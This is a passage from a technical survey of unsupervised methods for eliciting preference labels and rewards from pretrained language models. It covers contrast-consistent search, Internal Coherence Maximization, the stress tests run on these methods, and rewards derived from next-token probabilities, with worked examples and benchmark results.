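A pretrained model can also produce the comparisons itself. A developer writes claims of the form "answer A is better than answer B", has the model label each claim true or false, and trains a reward model on the labels. But a model that has only been pretrained often does little better than guessing when it labels one claim at a time. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a 2025 method, therefore chooses the labels for a whole set of claims together, so that each label fits the others.

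ICM follows an earlier method for finding out what a language model represents as true. That method relied on consistency alone, and it failed for a reason that also applies to preferences.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". The language model converts each text into a vector. CCS subtracts the average "Yes" vector from the one and the average "No" vector from the other, which removes most of the difference due to the last word alone. It then trains a probe p, which takes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1. Training needs no right answers. It looks for the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all the questions:

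[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared bracket is zero when p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would meet both conditions. The probe's answer is yes if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions meets these conditions. For any arbitrary set of answers, let h = 1 where the answer is yes and h = 0 where it is no. For a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the bracket becomes h − (1 − (1 − h)), which is zero. The minimum is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore reproduces the arbitrary answers exactly and has the lowest possible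 loss.

A further theorem covers probes that output intermediate probabilities. Replacing p with 1 − p on both texts of a question flips the probe's answer to it. This only changes the sign of the quantity in the bracket, so its square stays the same. The other term also stays the same, provided it is corrected to treat outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Flipping answers one question at a time can therefore turn any probe into one with any other set of answers and the same loss.

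If the questions are "Is A better than B?", every possible set of answers satisfies CCS, including cyclic ones. CCS is therefore even more permissive than the coherence axioms, which already allow n! strict orderings of n options. The theorems show that a probe exists for each set of answers, but not that a weighted sum can express all of these probes or that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends on salience.

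Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word perfectly. When they instead added a random opinion to each prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's. The researchers caution that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. CCS also gave much the same answers as principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, so the consistency condition probably had little effect.

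They expect stricter consistency conditions to have similar problems. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict what they write, and each of those sets of beliefs may be consistent. Preferences are probably a harder case than beliefs. Most people agree that cats are mammals because the facts constrain them, whereas two people can have opposite preferences that are equally coherent.

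### The ICM score

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, accept this criticism of CCS and add a condition that depends on what the model has learned. Let D be a set of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The mutual predictability of D is

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims in D).

To compute one term, the researchers prompt the pretrained model with all the other claims and their labels, followed by claim i, and record the probability it gives to label i. P(D) is never above zero, and is close to zero when each label is easy to predict from the rest.

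Giving every claim the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. ICM therefore counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ),

where c is 1 if the two labels contradict each other and 0 if they don't. For preferences, the rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Wen and colleagues take this to mean that the two claims need opposite labels, so labelling both true or both false is a contradiction. The overall score is

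U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is too slow.

Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets three answers: a full recipe, a recipe without flour, and an insult. The table shows four of the eight ways to label three claims about these answers. The probabilities are made up, and each row uses the same probability for all three labels to keep the sums simple.

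| Full beats flourless | Flourless beats full | Full beats insult | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | 0.90 | −0.32 | 0 | −15.8 |
| True | True | True | 0.85 | −0.49 | 2 | −26.4 |
| False | True | False | 0.80 | −0.67 | 0 | −33.5 |
| False | True | True | 0.60 | −1.53 | 0 | −76.6 |

The sensible labelling scores highest. Labelling every claim true is fairly predictable but contains a contradiction, which the double sum counts twice. The complete reversal (False, True, False) is as consistent as the sensible labelling and scores lower only because the model has learned from its training text that recipes with flour are better. With a principal component, a person had to decide which end of the scale was good, whereas in ICM the word "better" in the claim determines this.

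The arbitrary-feature theorem applies fully to I(D). If every claim comes with its mirror image, labelling either claim in each pair true and the other false gives I(D) = 0, so m pairs have 2ᵐ perfectly consistent labellings. The theorem doesn't apply to P(D), which ranks these labellings by the model's own probabilities, so ICM depends on the most predictable labelling being the one the developer wants.

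*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and several related methods as exact or approximate ways to maximise the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours. It proves that this works when the model's prior approximates the process that generated the data well, which for preference labels is the target's own judgement. The theorem therefore assumes that the model already represents the target's preferences roughly correctly, which is what elicitation is supposed to establish.

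### The search

Trying every labelling is impossible for realistic datasets, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically K = 8, and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw a claim, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled claims with a logical link to labelled ones get a much higher chance, for example 100 times as high.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current labels.
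4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent way to label the two claims and keep the one with the highest U(D).
5. Let Δ be the new score minus the old one. If Δ is positive, keep the change. Otherwise keep it with probability exp(Δ/T).

The search uses a "temperature" T, which at step n is 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n), with a floor of 0.01. Early on, when T is high, the search often accepts changes that lower the score, which helps it escape from a poor start. As T falls, it accepts such changes less often.

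In the pancake example, suppose the search has labelled "full beats flourless" and "full beats insult" true, with probability 0.9 each, so the score is −10.5. The search then draws "flourless beats full". The model, whose prompt contains two claims labelled true, labels this one true as well, which contradicts "full beats flourless". With "full beats insult" fixed at true, the consistent options score −15.8 and −76.6, so the repair keeps the sensible labelling, in which "full beats flourless" is true and "flourless beats full" is false.

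Now Δ is −5.3, even though the labels are right, because every added label contributes another negative term. At the starting temperature of 10, the search accepts the change with probability 59%. By the thousandth step, the temperature has fallen to about 1.3 and the probability is under 2%. A new label can still raise the score if it makes enough of the existing labels more predictable.

The repair step matters because the penalty for contradictions in U(D) is weak. At α = 50, a contradiction lowers U(D) only as much as a fall of 0.04 in P(D) does, and Wen and colleagues found that maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions. The search starts with random labels on only a few claims because with no labels, the model's context contained too little information about the task, and with random labels on every claim, the search often got stuck.

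These steps don't rule out longer cycles. If A is labeled better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, I(D) is still zero, because the rule only checks each claim against its reverse. Wen and colleagues suggest that mutual predictability also enforces subtler kinds of consistency, which might discourage cycles, but it doesn't guarantee transitivity. The preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only after someone fits a reward model that gives each answer a single score. For the three labels above, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie.

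### Results against human labels

The main preference experiment used Alpaca, a dataset of user requests with two answers each. Two answers can't form a cycle, so the results provide no evidence about transitivity. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label about 2,000 training examples with Llama 3.1 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, then fine-tuned the model on its own labels. They tested whether it could identify the answer that a majority vote of four people had chosen as more helpful and harmless.

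| Source of training labels | Accuracy on Alpaca |
|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% |
| One crowdworker per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |

A CCS probe reached 53.0%. ICM did slightly better than single crowdworkers at predicting what a group of people would say. With 933 test examples, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. Without the contradiction rule, ICM almost always ended up giving every claim the same label.

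Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The ICM labels worked better as examples in a prompt, and the researchers suspect this is because they match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors follow the model's standard for a good answer where it differs from people's, and a reward model could not average them out as it could random noise. This would be a concern if an agent optimised hard against that reward model.

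ICM can be much more accurate than human labellers on factual questions. When guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, it reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for five human annotators. It is less clear what would count as an equivalent result for preferences. A model may know better than one crowdworker what most people like, but it can't know better than the target what she likes, except where she would change her mind on reflection.

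The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The pretrained model judged the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" for 5,000 pairs of outputs. The texts were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers used a variant of ICM that splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses it to relabel the part left out. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes.

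A separate reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, at 2.5 times the speed on chat. This is good evidence that an ordering from ICM can survive a fair amount of optimisation, although the scores came from another reward model rather than from the people the assistant is meant to serve.

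On RewardBench, a standard test, the reward model trained on ICM labels averaged 79%, and the one trained on human labels for the same number of pairs had a higher average. Much of the difference came from two hard parts of the test, where most reward models were close to chance but the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that a reward model based on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku did better with ICM labels than with human ones, as did the assistant trained on it. For the stronger model, good human labels have so far worked better, but Wen and colleagues hope that unsupervised methods will come out ahead again once models are far better than people at the tasks in question.

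### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their method fail. They imagined someone who really likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and the researchers counted that poem as the preferred one. They asked Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The model can surely detect the word "sun". The rule "the sun poem wins" is also perfectly consistent, and a model that had worked out the rule would easily predict its labels. But the same is true of "the sun poem loses" and of rules about rhyme or length. Nothing in the model or the instruction connects this person with one rule rather than another. Wen and colleagues describe this in terms of salience, saying that the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

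Adding "this reader loves poems about the sun" to the instruction would presumably fix the problem, but the person would then have stated the preference in words, much as a developer did for the robot by writing "a humanoid robot kneeling". Wen and colleagues accept in their blog summary that people still have to write a task description or a set of principles, because ICM gives limited control over the model's behaviour.

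Most personal preferences are less odd than this one but have the same structure. Whether someone would rather take a late flight home or pay for a hotel depends on facts about her that a pretrained model has no access to. ICM can label the pair by what most people would choose, and that label will often be right. Where her preferences are unusual, the labels will be wrong but just as consistent, so nothing will indicate the error.

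### Simpler methods and larger datasets

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of ICM produce its results. They measured how far each simpler method closed the performance gap between an unaided model and one with correct labels.

The researchers' best simple method has a model label some examples without help, puts those labels into the prompt to label a new batch, and repeats. After each round, it marks the claim the model is more confident in as true and the other as false in each contradictory pair. This recovers 83–100% of the gap when the labels serve as examples in a prompt, and 91–99% when the researchers fine-tune on them. The method doesn't compute mutual predictability, but using each batch's labels to label the next probably increases it.

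Even random labels, when used in prompts, recovered 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model to within one percentage point of its accuracy with correct examples. The examples helped mostly by showing the model what the task looked like, which any example could do. Matching human labels on these datasets is weaker evidence than it first seemed, because correct labels added so little.

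Correct labels did have an advantage when the training set was larger. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased it from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, the accuracy of fine-tuning on correct labels rose by about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, mostly nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. This is probably because a large set of labels teaches the model things about people's judgements that it didn't already represent. The researchers did not test ICM at this size.

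They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without correct labels to check against would not have known to stop at the peak. Other researchers told them of similar problems. ICM is also slow, because each step recomputes the probability of every label so far. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, while the simple method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

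### Moral judgments

ICM's dependence on salience raises the question of which values are salient in pretrained models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset had 2,024 items sampled from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' judgements on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM's labels agreed with the crowdworkers at least 81% of the time for all four models, and models fine-tuned on those labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels.

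The other main dataset was ETHICS, which also contains the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant scenarios used in the principal-component experiments. Alizadeh and colleagues took 1,024 items from each of four parts. The table gives accuracy before and after ICM for two of the models.

| Part of ETHICS | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% → 86% | 67% → 96% |
| Utilitarianism | 52% → 60% | 49% → 60% |

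Accuracy on deontology and justice was in between for the Llama models. Utilitarianism was the hardest part for every model, and even Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose only from 76% to 82%. This is a poor sign for preference orderings, because only the utilitarian items involve comparing two outcomes. The others involve judging whether a single action or excuse is acceptable.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. That doesn't fit the items very well, since each pair only requires judging which of two experiences is more pleasant for one person. The wording may be part of the problem. Their example prompt contains a question about which statement is "more useful", followed by a claim about which is "more pleasant". Labels that follow usefulness could be just as predictable as labels that follow pleasantness.

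They also used ICM to label 4,000 items from the Norm Bank. A first reward model trained on these items labelled the rest of a training set of about 199,000, and a final reward model was trained on the full set. The final model agreed with the crowdworkers on 71.3–75.4% of test items, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. Crowdworkers supplied both the test labels and the comparison model's training labels, so these results concern widely shared moral opinions, and a high score gives a person with a minority view little assurance that the model reflects it.

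### Three stress tests

Most of these datasets make the task easier for unsupervised methods, because the quality researchers want is the most salient one, the labels are evenly split, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages. They tested CCS, principal components, repeated self-labelling in prompts and other methods on Llama 3.1 models. They didn't test ICM, and used the self-labelling method in its place because it takes less compute and has similar accuracy. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

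In a test of salience, models received pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, with one solution in each pair marked at random. When the mark was a note that a character agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. For a dataset of political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

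The political result is particularly bad for ICM-style preference labels, which rely on a written claim to define "better". If that claim can't override a more salient feature, a developer who asks for the answer a user would prefer might get labels that favor the more polite answer, or the one that agrees with the user's politics, and those labels would still pass every consistency check.

In the test with unbalanced data, the models had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after seeing unlabelled examples that were 99% or 100% safe. The score was the chance of ranking a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. No fully unsupervised method scored above 0.75, but a probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with the larger model. Imbalance is less of a problem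 for preference comparisons, because exactly half of the claims are true if every pair appears in both orders. It could be a problem if a developer asked the model to label single outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, because unacceptable outcomes may be rare in the data.

The last test mixed the mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence on both. Every method without access to the right answers stayed below 60%. Combining many probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

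The person who can't compare losing the pyramids with losing the giant panda would easily choose a full pancake recipe over an insult. These methods would probably label both comparisons with about the same confidence, so a developer couldn't use the labels' confidence to find the gaps in her preferences.

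## Rewards computed from next-token probabilities

ICM prompts a pretrained model with claims about which answer is better. A simpler method would be to rank the answers by the probability the model assigns them. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a theoretical case for almost exactly this. They claim that any language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. A developer can compute it from the model's ordinary outputs without comparisons or further training.

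### Deriving the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour comes from an expert who acts well by those rewards. The version used here allows for some randomness, so the expert takes better actions more often than worse ones.

For a language model, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is s with a added at the end. The model gives every possible next token a number called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The reward then takes three steps:

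1. Read the logit of token a as Q(s, a), the total reward a writer can expect from choosing a and continuing well, plus a bonus for keeping later choices varied.
2. Define the value of a state as V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)).
3. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, Q(s, a) is the reward for a plus the value of the state it leads to. Therefore r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

Li, Xu and colleagues include a temperature α that sets how random the expert is, so V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α). Their experiments use a sampling temperature of 1, and the formulas here use α = 1.

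Logits can be read as Q because next-token training and inverse reinforcement learning have the same solution. Next-token training adjusts the logits to maximise Q(s, a) − V(s), which is each token's log-probability, over the tokens of the training text. Inverse reinforcement learning adjusts Q to maximise the same expression, once the values of the intermediate states cancel.

The equivalence assumes that the training text is near-optimal expert behaviour and that each action has a determinate result, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states. The second assumption holds for text generation, since adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text. The interpretation of the reward depends on the first. The algebra works for any text, so a model trained only on spam has an endogenous reward that treats spam as near-optimal behaviour.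 Interpreting the reward as what people want requires the normative assumption that people write what they value. This assumption can't be confirmed from the text, because behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a writer's goals from her skill in pursuing them.

### From token rewards to a ranking

Since log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where π is the model's probability, the reward for a token is also

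r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

To score a whole answer, we add up the rewards of its tokens. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes. For an answer y to a prompt x,

r(y) = log π(y|x) + V(x) − V(end).

V(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so if the value after the end of the text is zero, the total is the log-probability of the answer plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues treat all answers as having the same length, with padding after the end-of-text token, and set Q to zero beyond the last step. V(end) is then the log-sum-exp of a row of zeros, which is the log of the vocabulary size rather than zero, but it is still the same for every answer. Using the network's actual logits after the last token would make V(end) vary between answers, and the total would no longer be the log-probability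 plus a constant.

Suppose answer A has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and answer B has two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A's probability is 0.20 and B's is 0.09, so A's total reward is higher by log(0.20/0.09), or about 0.80. In the Bradley-Terry model, the expert would then prefer A with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.09), or about 69% of the time.

For a single prompt, the theory yields only a ranking of answers by likelihood. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it covers any text a person could write. Comparing answers across prompts requires further assumptions, because V(x) then matters.

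### When likelihood tracks preference

If the prompt is "This summer she is going to", a model will rank Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam by how often people in such texts go to each city. If the prompt is "Of the three, the city she would most like to visit is", the same calculation predicts her preference. The prediction will be good if the prompt or the training text contains enough information about her. Otherwise it will reflect what people in general say they like.

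Prompts can change the ordering a great deal. Li, Xu and colleagues took pairs of answers suited to different professional domains and described one domain in the prompt. When the prompt described the academic domain, the endogenous reward was higher for the right answer in 77% of academic pairs. When it described literature and art, this fell to 32% of the same pairs, so the new prompt reversed the ranking in at least 44% of them. The researchers present this as a way to personalise rewards, and it may work, but the person still has to describe what she wants.

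*IPO* (2025) describes another way to make likelihood relevant. The prompt contains an answer and asks the model to judge it, and the score is the model's probability of "Yes" versus "No". The probability of the answer itself isn't used. The choice of prompt matters here too, and the researchers built an automated procedure to find the most effective one for each category of question.

Scoring the answer's own tokens has several problems that the judging prompt avoids, one of which is that the score depends on length. Every token's log-probability is zero or less, so each extra token tends to lower the total. Ten tokens with probability 0.5 each have a total log-probability of −6.9, and forty tokens with probability 0.8 each have −8.9. The short answer scores higher, even though each of its tokens is less probable. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025), which derived the same telescoping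 sum a few months earlier, divides the total by the number of tokens. The long answer then scores higher, with an average of −0.22 against −0.69. Neither the total nor the average is closely related to how useful an answer is.

The reward also depends on how an answer is worded. Suppose a model gives a good answer a probability of 0.5, spread evenly over fifty phrasings, and gives a mediocre answer a probability of 0.05 in a single stock phrase. Each phrasing of the good answer has a probability of only 0.01, so it scores lower than the mediocre one. Cosine similarity had a related weakness with political opinions, where it gave more weight to shared vocabulary than to shared views.

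Likelihood also favours text that resembles the model's own. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a slight tendency of this kind even in reward models trained on comparisons, which rank answers from the language model they were built on higher than other reward models do. When the reward is just the model's log-probability, there is no training on comparisons to counteract this.

### Equal probabilities, different rewards

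The model's probabilities determine the total reward for an answer, up to a constant for the prompt, but not the rewards for individual tokens. Adding the same number c(s) to every logit in state s leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. But it raises V(s) by c(s), so the reward for a token changes by c(s) − c(s′).

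The table shows the results for A and B. In the first and last rows, every logit equals a log-probability, so V is zero everywhere. The middle row adds 3 to all the logits in the state after A's first token.

| Answer | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| A, with 3 added | −3.69 | 2.08 | −1.61 |
| B | −0.11 | −2.30 | −2.41 |

After the change, A's first token looks like a bad mistake and its second like a brilliant recovery, although no probability has changed.

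*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves a more general version of this result. The log-probability is a valid reward, under which every state has a value of zero, and it differs from the true reward by a term that cancels in this way. The reward is unique only once the researcher chooses a normalisation, a rule that picks one candidate.

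The training method in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses the same freedom to define a separate energy function inside a language model. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) treats V(s) as a measure of the model's confidence about the next token rather than of expected reward. In a puzzle game, this measure correlated with how much rewards varied between attempts, but only on the tokens that specified actions. V(s) may therefore contain useful information in a particular network, but next-token training doesn't determine what it means.

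Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, claim that the ambiguity disappears. They argue that the softmax has to normalise over the vocabulary at every step, that this anchors V, and that the endogenous reward is therefore the unique reward of minimal norm that fits the data. (A norm measures the overall size of a set of numbers, for example by the square root of the sum of their squares.)

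This gets the role of the softmax backwards, because normalisation is the reason the added constant has no effect on the probabilities. Take a prompt with two possible one-token answers, each with probability 0.5, and a value of zero after the end. Logits of 0 and 0 give rewards of 0 and 0, and logits of 5 and 5 give rewards of 5 and 5. The softmax turns both pairs of logits into the same probabilities, but only the first pair has minimal norm. Imposing a minimal-norm condition could select a unique reward, but Chen and colleagues do not show that next-token training imposes one. Even if it did, the result would depend on the choice of norm, and there is no reason to think people's preferences are the smallest ones consistent with their writing.

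This ambiguity does not affect the ranking of whole answers to one prompt as long as every token's reward has the same weight. If later tokens have less weight, the values no longer cancel. With a weight of 0.95 on the second token, A's total is −1.56 and B's is −2.29. Adding 15 to the logits after A's first token lowers A's total to −2.31, below B's. A shift that large is unlikely at one token, but smaller ones could add up over a long answer.

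### Benchmark results

The score that Li, Xu and colleagues tested gives later tokens less weight. Their derivation has no discount, but their code multiplies the reward for token h by γʰ⁻¹, or by β once γʰ⁻¹ falls below β. Their reason for the discount is that earlier tokens influence later ones. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, γ was 0.93 and β was 0.03. In an answer of 500 tokens, the first 49 then have about the same total weight as the other 451. The benchmarked ranking therefore differs from a ranking by likelihood and depends on arbitrary constants in the logits.

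The results were nevertheless good. The table compares the endogenous reward with three ways of prompting the same language model for a judgement, and with the two best of four trained reward models.

| Method | Average accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 70.1% |
| Nemotron reward model (340 billion parameters) | 69.5% |
| Asking whether an answer is good | 64.6% |
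| Asking which of two answers is better | 61.4% |
| Asking for a score from 1 to 10 | 44.2% |

The endogenous reward's lead over Skywork is too small to mean anything. Its lead over the prompted judgements is more interesting, although the ten-point scale is a weak baseline. Scoring on that scale picked the better answer in only 15.5% of code pairs, far below chance, which suggests that ties counted as errors. The endogenous reward did best on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%), and was not much better than guessing on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). On the pairs classed as hard in the benchmark, it reached 49.4%. The researchers describe their results as initial, and some of their averages don't match the subject scores beside them.

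On Multifaceted-Bench, where each pair comes with a description of a user's preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for asking which answer was better. The margin ranged from 0.3 percentage points in one part of the benchmark to about 7 in another.

These comparisons used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model already trained to follow instructions. Such training usually uses demonstrations of good answers and often people's preferences between answers as well. If this model's training included such preferences, they indirectly influenced the reward. The theory is about models trained on next-token prediction, but the benchmarks don't show how well the reward works for a model that has only been pretrained.

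### The error bounds

Li, Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about how large the errors in the endogenous reward can be. Both assume an expert who is optimal for the true reward, apart from the randomness that the temperature allows. Let H be the number of tokens in an answer, and let ε be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token in any context.

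By the first theorem, the expert's chance of preferring one answer to another under the Bradley-Terry model differs from the chance computed from the endogenous reward by at most αHε/2. With α = 1 and H = 200 tokens, this bound is 100ε. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.01. That would require the model to match the expert's probability to within about 1% for every token in every context, including very rare ones.

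The other theorem, about reinforcement learning, limits how much less true reward a model earns than the expert. The gap is at most proportional to H²ε for the original model and to Hε for a model trained on the endogenous reward. The square reflects compounding errors, because one odd token can lead the model into unfamiliar contexts where it makes more mistakes. The proof also assumes that each token's true reward lies between 0 and 1 and that training finds the exact optimum. Both results are upper limits, so the trained model won't necessarily do better in a particular case.

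If the expert is optimal in this sense, the telescoping sum implies that the answers she is more likely to write have more true reward. A model that has learned her probabilities accurately will then do well by always giving the most likely answer. But the assumption of optimality is false on many topics for an actual population of writers, who repeat common mistakes more often than they state rare insights.

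The gain also depends on training without the bonus for varied choices. With the bonus at the same temperature, the best policy for the endogenous reward is the original model, because the reward was constructed to make that model optimal. Without the bonus or a discount, the best policy is to always write the single most probable answer. The theorem therefore describes the benefit of making a model favor its most probable answers more strongly, and it adds no information about what people want.

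### Training on the reward

Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, using a frozen copy of the model to compute the endogenous reward. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8. In their example, the original model drifted into writing Python code, while the trained one gave a clear solution. They didn't train a comparison model on a different reward, so part of the gain may come from tidier answers. They used a γ of 0.95, which gives the 200th token a weight of about 0.00004, so the reward could hardly depend on whether a long solution ended with the right number.

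*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tests likelihood as a reward more directly. The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on rewards computed from the models' own probabilities. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned models on three sets of prompts. Further training on the plain log-probability made the answers worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, with win rates ranging from 40.3% to 50.6% across all 12. The researchers attribute this to the bias towards short answers.

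To correct this, they subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning, so the reward measures how much more probable a token became during the second half. This largely removed the length bias, and win rates rose to between 55.2% and 66.8%. Performance was best with no discount, which differs from the weighting Li, Xu and colleagues chose.

A variant that kept the V terms had win rates of 51.8% to 63.5%. As printed, its formula is the endogenous reward, so these results are some evidence for that reward. But without a discount, the formula should rank complete answers exactly as the plain log-probability does, provided the value at the end of the text is zero. The large difference in results suggests that the two experiments handled the end of the text differently, or that only one of them kept the subtraction.

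Chen and colleagues report that training on the endogenous reward raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 46.2% to 53.9%. They still regard the reward as biased towards imitation, because it measures how likely a step is rather than whether it is sound. Their own method reached 65.2%, but it learns from sampled solutions whose final answers pass a check. That check adds information from outside the model's probabilities, and personal preferences have no answer key to check against. Li, Xu and colleagues also warn that bias could lead a model trained this way to reward itself for false or harmful outputs that fit its learned patterns. They suggest occasional corrections from people.

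### Language models trained as implicit reward models

The name "implicit reward model" usually refers to a model that scores an answer by β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is normally the model before preference training and β is a constant. An explicit reward model instead applies a linear layer to the network's final vector for the answer, as in ordinary reward modelling. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same comparisons and Bradley-Terry loss.

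The implicit models were usually less accurate than the explicit models on new comparisons of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated answers. On mathematics and code, which were new domains for both, they did about as well or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the implicit models' reliance on particular tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it, whereas an explicit model computes rewards from final vectors, which tend to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

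All these models were trained on preference data, so the study shows how scores based on token probabilities generalise from comparisons. It bears only indirectly on the endogenous reward, which isn't learned from comparisons. The endogenous reward probably also depends on exact wording, since it too is computed from the probabilities of specific tokens.

Razin and colleagues also found that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so they reject the idea that having to learn both explains why implicit models do badly. They trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but never produced one. This is possible because its score measures how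 much an answer's probability has changed from π_ref, so a correct answer can score well while remaining very improbable.

The undiscounted endogenous reward is not computed relative to π_ref, so it can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one only if the model's most probable answer is correct.

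## Utilities fitted to a language model's own choices

The endogenous reward ranks answers by how likely a language model is to write them. A more direct way to get an ordering is to ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and fit utilities to the answers. The agent is the language model itself, and its answers are full preference data that are inexpensive to collect and not affected by respondent fatigue.

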